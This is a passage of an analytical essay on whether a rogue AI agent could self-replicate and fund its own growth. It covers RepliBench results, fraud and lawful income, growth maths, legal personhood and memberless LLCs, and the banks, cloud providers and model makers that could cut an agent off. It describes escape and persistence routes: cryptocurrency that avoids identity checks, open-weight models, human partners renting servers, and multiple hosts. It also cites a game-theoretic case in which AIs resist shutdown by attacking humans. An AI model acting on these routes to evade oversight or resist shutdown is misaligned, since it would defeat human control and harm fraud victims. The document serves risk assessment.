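An agent would have to rent all 20 machines at once, even though each of the 300 copies they run costs only about $1.07 an hour. With $10,000 it could rent them for 31 hours, and by then it would need to have found its first customers or victims. A small agent would have to use a weaker model that fits on cheaper hardware, or buy tokens from an AI company, which could close its account.

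### Why the threat can rank below others

METR nevertheless gave rogue replication lower priority than other threats. A good reason for this is that an AI can be dangerous without escaping or earning anything. An AI skilled enough to run a large hidden business could probably also do serious damage inside the company that built it. It might have far more compute there, paid for by someone else, and perhaps little supervision.

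Early models also fell far short of the necessary skill. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, cites METR's finding that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Autonomous replication would require handling tasks that take people weeks. Models have improved a good deal since then, but long projects remain harder for them than short ones.

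Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of finishing a project that would take a person 40 hours, and setting up a business that finds its own clients would take 160. If the risk of a fatal mistake stays constant, the AI has to get through four such stretches in a row, and it succeeds about 6% of the time:

0.5⁴ = 0.0625

The risk of failure may fall as a project goes on, because an AI that has survived the early stages has often understood the task. Under one plausible curve for this falling risk, the chance of success is 16%. An AI that could afford ten independent attempts would have a 48% to 83% chance of succeeding at least once, with the higher figure based on that 16%. Extra attempts would not improve the odds if they all failed for the same reason, such as a phone check that no copy can pass.

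### What RepliBench measured

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying compute from a cloud provider. On 11 of the evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time.

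In RepliBench, the models did best at obtaining money and compute, and had more trouble installing themselves on new hardware and keeping their access to it. This is nearly the opposite of what happened to the agents at OpenLife and Bottleneck Labs, which could run for weeks or send thousands of emails but could not find customers. The results probably differ because RepliBench uses simplified tasks, which can test whether an agent knows how to open an account or place an order but cannot easily test whether strangers will pay it.

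An AI would also have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of success at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate. Its results cover models released up to October 2025, so they probably understate what current models can do.

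A newer test suggests that copying is not the hardest part. The software in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* uses fixed rules, without a language model, to decide when to rent another server. In a simulation with €10,000 and no income, it grew to 33 servers before the money ran out on day 153, so a growing number of servers does not show that a system is earning money.

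With a simulated income, the group kept between 40 and 80 servers running for 510 days, starting 268 new ones and losing 190. Each server inherited a level of caution, which determined how much money it kept in reserve before starting another. The less cautious servers multiplied faster when income was high, and the cautious ones survived pauses in income no better, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Over time this favoured servers that took more risk. Real agents might develop the same tendency, though they would also face closures and competitors that the simulation left out.

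### Competition from criminals and lawful businesses

An AI with all these skills would still have to take its income from someone. In a fraud market, it would compete with criminals who can use the same models and already have helpers and ways of collecting money. It could not count on a 5% share just because it works quickly.

More fraud would also make people and banks more careful, and twice as many fraudsters pursuing the same victims may not make twice as much money in total. AI could approach many people whom human criminals do not have time for, so the market could plausibly grow for a while. But METR's estimate takes a share of existing losses, and nobody knows how large those losses could become before banks changed how they handle payments.

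Lawful income would run into falling prices. Suppose 1,000 copies each earn $20 an hour and cost $1 to run. Together they make a profit of $19,000 an hour. If 10,000 copies look for the same kind of work and push the price down to $4, they make

10,000 × ($4 − $1) = $30,000 an hour

so ten times as many copies earn only about 1.6 times as much. If the price falls to $1, they earn nothing. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly 10 cents per post. It could have written another 2,000 easily enough, but readers would not have had more time to read them.

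As with freelance work, the price would also fall because competitors keep switching to better models, while an AI that escapes with a copy of itself has only the old one. Someone who owned GPT-3 in 2011, when computers could write only crude text, could probably have made a fortune, but a business built on it today would lose its customers to anyone using a current model.

One of the two main replies is that the AI could upgrade by buying access to newer models or improving itself. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes a cycle in which an agent watches its profits, tests a new method and goes back to the old one if the new one fails. But the paper finds little evidence that agents can support themselves for long in realistic conditions.

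The other reply is that a highly capable AI would not have to sell ordinary work. Karnofsky expects each copy might match an unusually well-paid scientist, engineer or trader, and that together the copies could develop new technologies. Competition would not push down the price of an invention that nobody else could make. This is the strongest argument for very rapid growth, and evidence from agents that sell logos or CV-writing does little to refute it. But the AI would have to be ahead of everyone else, including the company that trained it. If that company runs the same model on a hundred times as much hardware, it will probably make most of the discoveries first.

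### Whether sellers of compute would refuse

Some critics of the rogue replication argument accept that AI crime would be hard to stop but think it would be much easier to stop the AI from spending the proceeds on compute. A larger operation is also easier to find. The 21,000 copies in the earlier example would need more than 11,000 graphics processors, housed in buildings that someone owns.

Those who think sellers' refusal to supply the AI with computing power would fail reply that the chips are already spread around the world, and that some sellers rent out machines with eight powerful processors without asking who the customer is. If one country tightened its rules, sellers elsewhere could take the business. Karnofsky adds that human allies could rent property and servers for the AI. The rentals would be in those people's names, so authorities who found them would have trouble recognising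 that the AI was using them.

Both sides may be right, because they are partly arguing about different amounts of computing power. People who expect rogue AIs to be hard to eliminate do not necessarily expect them to control even 5% of the world's processors. They can accept that the world would shut such AIs out of most of the supply, and that this would become easier as chipmakers screened buyers more carefully.

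The AI would grow more slowly even if only some sellers refused to deal with it. If it had to pay $6 an hour for each processor because most sellers turned it away, $200 million would pay for about 7,000 copies instead of 21,000. Identity rules for cloud customers could have this effect even if some buyers evaded them.

### From $10,000 to $1 billion

An AI that starts with $10,000 has to multiply its money by 100,000 to reach $1 billion. That takes 16.6 doublings. If its money grows by a fraction r each month after all costs, the number of months is

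n = ln(100,000) / ln(1 + r)

| Growth per month | Time to double | $10,000 to $1 million | $10,000 to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.2 months | 94 months | 236 months |
| 10% | 7.3 months | 48 months | 121 months |
| 20% | 3.8 months | 25 months | 63 months |
| 50% | 1.7 months | 11 months | 28 months |

An AI growing at 10% a month needs ten years, by which time its original model would be far out of date. At 50% a month it needs less than two and a half years. Much of the disagreement about self-financed growth is therefore about the monthly rate, and no trial has yet shown that an agent could sustain even a small positive rate.

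The growth rate would also change as the AI's capital grew. With $10,000, one bad week or one frozen account could end the venture. With $1 million, the AI could run several businesses and survive the loss of one, and it might grow faster for a time. Later it would run out of good opportunities. With $1 billion, growing 50% a month would require a profit of $500 million in the next month.

METR's fraud figure gives a rough idea of where growth would start to slow. Suppose the AI can earn at most $200 million a year from fraud, or $16.7 million a month, all of it profit. If it grows by 10% a month, it reaches that limit after about 102 months, when it has $167 million. It then adds $16.7 million a month and needs another 50 months to reach $1 billion.

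An AI that grows by 50% a month reaches the limit much sooner, after 20 months, when it has only $33 million. It then needs another 58 months, for a total of 78 instead of the 28 in the table. For most of that time, it grows by the same dollar amount each month, which is a shrinking percentage of what it has. To get back to 50% a month, it would have to keep finding new sources of income, each larger than the last.

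Whenever the AI loses half its money, to a seizure or a bad trade, it has to repeat one doubling, which takes more than seven months if its money grows 10% a month. If it lost half its money every seven months, it would not grow in the long run.

### Rivals that can spend before they earn

Companies with investors do not have to wait for these doublings. Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Its other operating costs were about $5.3 billion, which alone exceeded its revenue. Some of those costs may have been shares given to staff rather than cash, but outside capital clearly paid for a large part of the hardware.

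Sales then caught up quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 to more than $11.5 billion a year later. That is about 25% a month, which would be impressive for an agent with $10,000, and Anthropic sustained it at a far larger scale. The comparison with the table is loose because revenue is not accumulated money.

By 2026, customers were covering Anthropic's day-to-day costs. The research firm Sacra puts its operating cash flow at $6.6 billion for the first nine months of the year, compared with an outflow of $2 billion in the same period of 2025. Over those nine months it spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure. But the company planned to spend $518 billion on cloud services, computing and infrastructure in the coming years, which is about seven and a half years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. Few suppliers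 would accept a commitment that large from a business backed only by its current earnings.

In November 2026 Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company would sell 97% of the shares and existing shareholders the rest. An AI that started with $10,000 would need more than three years to accumulate $81 billion if its money grew 50% a month, and almost 14 years if it grew 10% a month.

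A self-financing AI would compete directly for rented hardware with companies that have this money. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, nearly 200 times what the AI could spend in a quarter on an income of $200 million a year. Sacra reports that about $5 billion of higher-cost, short-term compute was the main reason Anthropic's profit margin fell. An AI renting machines by the hour would probably seek the same kind of spare capacity, and it could not outbid a customer that accepts lower profits to get it.

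Judging by this comparison, a rogue AI is unlikely to overtake the leading companies on earnings alone unless it has abilities they lack. But it could do harm without overtaking them, and 21,000 copies of a capable model would be a serious problem even if Anthropic were running millions.

Anthropic's leaders have also given up less control for outside capital than a lender or shareholder might like. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and a separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can appoint a majority of the board. The Dutch East India Company went further and gave its shareholders no votes at all. Anthropic's new shareholders can sell their shares to someone else or refuse to buy the next issue, but the company would keep the $81 billion it already has.

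## What law, banks and suppliers still control when an AI has no investors

An AI that has never taken outside capital still has an owner, because US law treats an AI system like other software, as the property of whoever created it. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the owner may copy, change or delete the system and keep whatever it earns. In their view, an AI cannot fund its own projects, because the company that owns it also owns all its time and income. The same presumably applies to an AI that has escaped, though the company would have to find the money before claiming it.

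An agent can also earn less because it lacks legal rights. An AI cannot make an enforceable contract, so a client can take the finished work and refuse to pay. Suppose again that a $100 job costs $20 to attempt and succeeds 30% of the time. If every satisfied client pays, the agent keeps an average of $10 per attempt. If a third of them refuse, it takes in an average of $20 per attempt, which only covers its costs. It could ask for payment in advance, but clients have little reason to trust an unknown seller.

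### State laws against AI personhood

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties, such as owning property or answering a lawsuit. Companies have it, but some US states have ruled it out for AI. Fox News reports that Idaho's H.B. 720 of 2022 reserves legal rights and personhood for human beings. A 2024 Utah law bars government bodies from granting or recognising personhood in AI. Missouri legislators have introduced a bill that would keep AI systems from owning property or holding corporate roles.

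Similarly, Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems nonsentient and prohibit them from owning property, leading a business, marrying or bearing liability (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025). The Ohio House of Representatives' page on the bill, *House Bill 469* (2025), lists committee hearings on 21 October and 4 November 2025 and shows that the committee had not sent the bill to the full House by April 2026. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the legislature's two-year session ends in December 2026.

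The bill links personhood to sentience, which the law does not normally do. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) notes that corporations, trusts and states have legal standing without being conscious. They have this standing because it helps people pool assets, make long-term contracts and settle who is liable.

These laws would change little for an agent that is already earning money. AI systems had no legal personhood before, so a ban mainly prevents officials from granting it later, and an agent that holds the key to a wallet can spend the money without legally owning it. Under Ohio's approach, if somebody anonymously launched an agent that defrauded people, the victims could not hold the AI liable and would not know which person to sue.

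*Self-Sovereign Agent* considers a limited kind of legal personhood, under which victims could sue the agent itself and a court could fine it or make it carry insurance. However, people could then launch an agent for profit and leave it to take the blame.

### The argument that property rights would keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein want to give some AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Their proposal covers AIs that have their own goals and could put up a serious fight against humans, but could not be sure of winning. They describe the relationship between humans and such an AI as a game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

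| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by holding off. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. The AIs get more by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could each have had 3,000.

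Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect humans to shut them down. A law against deleting them might help, but only under certain conditions. Salib and Goldstein suppose that humans keep making the AIs work for them but treat them better, so that humans get 3,500 and the AIs get 1,500. The AIs would then rather obey than fight for 1,000. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such deal would be possible, because the two sides would together need more than 4,000. The AIs would need more than 1,000 to prefer obeying, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer the deal to leaving the AIs alone.

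Humans and AIs could not rely on a peace treaty, because whichever side broke it and won would control the courts. But they could make ordinary bargains that a court can enforce, such as trading a vaccine design for computing time. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful attack. The AIs must also be able to own property, or anyone could take what they had earned.

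The argument depends on trade continuing for a very long time. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, the lower value that people place on later gains, and write that including it would generally just mean more trades. That is true only if the discount is tiny. Suppose there is a 1% chance after each trade that it was the last. All the expected trades together are then worth

3 / 0.01 = 300

which is far less than 5,000. Trade beats attack only if that chance is below 0.06%. The payoffs are invented, so this does not refute the argument, but it does mean that peace depends on how much the trades are worth compared with what an attacker could seize.

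Even with trade, humans and AIs might still attack because each expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein accept this and suggest granting AIs the rights early, while they are still weak. Humans would then be giving up income they could have taken by force, which would make their promise to respect those rights more believable.

Humans would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She would lose $500 of work, so she pays a slower accountant $300. An AI short of chips might similarly pay people to maintain its servers so it could use the chips for something else. This works only while the chip time saved is worth more than the person's pay, and more efficient hardware could change that. Salib and Goldstein accept that if energy were the scarce resource, the AI would have a reason to take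 the power supply and let people starve.

The most serious worry is that an AI would use its retained earnings to become strong enough to win a conflict with humans. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to an AI's legal rights. An AI could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve its own abilities without human oversight, and it might have to report how it used its compute. If it broke the rules, it could lose money or the right to make certain deals. These duties resemble loan covenants, except that a court would enforce them instead of a lender. Lenders usually waive a breach, but a court could not safely be so lenient with an AI that might soon be too powerful to punish.

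In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi makes the related argument that AIs that own property would have a reason to protect everyone's, because an AI that helped take property from humans might be the next to lose its own. He would not extend these rights to current models. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says the rights should go to AIs whose desires persist from one context to another, and that Claude Opus 4.5 does not qualify.

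Lawmakers could also revoke an AI's property rights. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) lists "derogability", the fact that corporations' rights can be restricted, among the problems with treating AIs like corporations. An AI that expected to lose its property after the next election would have less reason to avoid conflict with humans. Property rights might still be worth trying with AIs that humans could no longer reliably control. Today's agents can barely sell a $5 book, and giving them property rights would remove one way of controlling them without preventing any war.

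### Companies without members

An AI might get most of these rights without a new law. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, proposed using the limited liability company (LLC), a common US business form. An LLC's owners, called members, set its rules in a contract called an operating agreement.

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives four steps:

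1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software and its equipment to the company.
4. The founder resigns, which leaves the company with no members.

If the company survives the last step, it can own property, sign contracts and sue on the software's behalf. It could also keep everything it earns, because nobody would be left to demand a dividend.

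Matt Scherer, a critic of the idea, argues that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member left. Bayern replies that the founder could set up two LLCs, make each a member of the other and then resign from both. Each company would have a member, but no human would be in charge of either. In a piece for Oxford's law faculty blog, Bayern (2019) asks how a company with no members differs from one with thousands who can act only unanimously. He also thinks one state willing to allow such companies would be enough, because other states normally accept the internal rules of a company formed elsewhere.

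Another critic, Lynn LoPucki, writes in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that Bayern has demonstrated that anyone can give an algorithm legal personhood in this way. But LoPucki fears the result and, according to Bayern, has written that the survival of the human race may depend on rejecting the argument's premises.

Ohio's ban on AI leadership of a business might not prevent this arrangement. A court would first have to decide whether software named in an operating agreement counts as leading the company, and a founder could form the company in another state.

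Regulators could still fine a memberless company, and the state could dissolve it. If somebody sued the company and it failed to respond, it would lose by default, so Bayern suggests paying a lawyer in advance to defend it. An agent that used such a company could enforce its contracts, but a court could also find and seize its money more easily.

### Identity checks

US banks generally have to identify a person who controls a company before they open an account for it. A company with no members would have nobody to name unless it hired a manager, who could then empty the account.

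Mona, the agent that manages Andon Labs' loss-making café in Stockholm, could not get BankID, an app linked to a person's national identity number. According to the Israeli news site ynet, almost any business step in Sweden requires BankID, from signing a contract to contacting the authorities. Mona looked for an internet supplier that did not ask for it, as it had done for electricity, and arranged fibre with a company called Bahnhof by email.

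Mona had no BankID, which limited its choice of suppliers but did not close the café. An agent without one may pay more, because it cannot buy from the cheapest seller if that seller requires identification. Mona also had a real company behind it, and an agent without one would have had more trouble with the lease and the permits.

### Wallets that need no bank

Software can use cryptocurrency to avoid banks and their identity checks. Bayern pointed this out in 2014, and Automaton's agents already do it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* names two services, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, that sell access to AI models for cryptocurrency, and says some cloud companies accept it too. An agent that works entirely online might therefore pay its running costs without using a bank.

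The agent would have more trouble buying anything physical or hiring people. Few landlords accept bitcoin, and most employees want ordinary wages. It would have to sell its cryptocurrency first, usually through an exchange that checks customers' identities. Transfers on the main networks are also public, so an exchange can refuse coins that investigators have traced to a fraud.

Stablecoins give outsiders more control than bitcoin does, because the companies that issue the largest ones can freeze the coins in a particular wallet. An agent could hold bitcoin instead, but its price moves a lot. If an agent kept a month's running costs in bitcoin and the price fell by 20%, it would run out of money about six days early.

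### Identity rules for cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department was mainly worried about foreign hackers and governments, but the identity checks would also make it harder for an AI to rent a server under an invented name.

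Such a rule would not bind sellers abroad, and an American could still rent a server and let an agent use it.

### When the model's maker withdraws it

An agent that rents its model can suddenly lose access to it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could give access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The firm calls these export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented.

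Anthropic disabled both models the same day, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The order covered only non-US nationals, but a company that does not know every user's nationality can hardly obey it without cutting off Americans too. Late in June the government let some "trusted" US organisations use Mythos 5, according to a Reuters report carried by Aaj TV, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The next day, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available again worldwide.

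The government could act quickly because few people had to agree to the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed it and did not need to.

The order would have left an agent running on Fable 5 without its model for up to 19 days, however much money it had. The agent would have kept its files and wallet but could not have done any work. Nobody had to find the agent or prove it had done anything wrong. One letter to a supplier stopped everyone who depended on two models, whereas an investor can cut off funding only to a venture it has invested in.

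The measure is also hard to use against a single agent because it cuts off every lawful customer as well. An agent could get around it by switching to another company's model, if its software allowed the switch and the other company accepted it as a customer. Model makers can also close individual accounts, which is far more precise, but they first have to notice a problem with the account.

An open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download and run it, removes this dependence. Once an agent has a copy, the developer cannot take it back, but the agent still needs a machine to run it on. If the model needs eight processors at $2 an hour each, a machine costs

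8 × $2 × 24 = $384 a day

whether or not there is any work. An agent that takes in an average of $30 per attempt would have to make 13 attempts a day just to pay for it. It could instead buy tokens for the same open model from one of several hosting companies. It would then pay only for what it used, and if one company closed its account, it could move to another.

Open models usually trail the best closed ones, so the agent would often compete with sellers whose models succeed more often. As with the freelancer that kept an old model, the market price could fall below what the work costs the agent to do. An agent that uses an open model to be harder to shut down might therefore have to accept a lower income or find work where having the best model matters less.

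### Why suppliers watch less closely than investors

Investors have a reason to monitor a venture because they lose money if it fails. A cloud company that collects its fee in advance loses nothing when a customer goes bankrupt, so it has no financial reason to ask what the customer does. An AI agent has to pay for compute far more often than the Dutch East India Company had to find new lenders, but the agent's suppliers may never check anything except whether it has paid.

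Each supplier also sees only a small part of what the agent does. The model's maker may see the text it writes, the exchange sees its transfers, and the cloud company sees that it rents a machine. A lender can demand accounts that cover the whole business. Without a lender, someone would have to combine the suppliers' information, and would first need a reason to look.

It also matters how many of them have to say yes. The English East India Company needed £35,000 in 1603 and could raise it only because many members paid. An agent that wants to keep going needs just one host. Suppose it approaches ten cloud companies, and each independently has a 90% chance of turning it away. The chance that at least one accepts is

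1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

but if the agent wants to grow and needs five of the ten, its chance is only about 0.2%. Checks that work most of the time can therefore limit an agent's growth without stopping it from running. If all ten followed the same rule or shared a list of banned customers, even one server would be hard to get.

A human partner can get an agent past most of these checks by opening a bank account or renting a server in their own name. *Self-Sovereign Agent* mentions RentaHuman, a website where agents already hire people for tasks in the physical world. But the partner then has power over the agent, much as an investor would. In the example with $30 of income and $20 of costs per attempt, a partner who asked for a third of the income would take the whole $10 surplus.

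The partner could also keep all the money, and an agent without legal rights could not sue to recover it. The agent could reduce that risk by leaving only small sums in the partner's account or by using several partners. Each partner could report the agent to the police, although one who shares the profits or fears prosecution may prefer not to.
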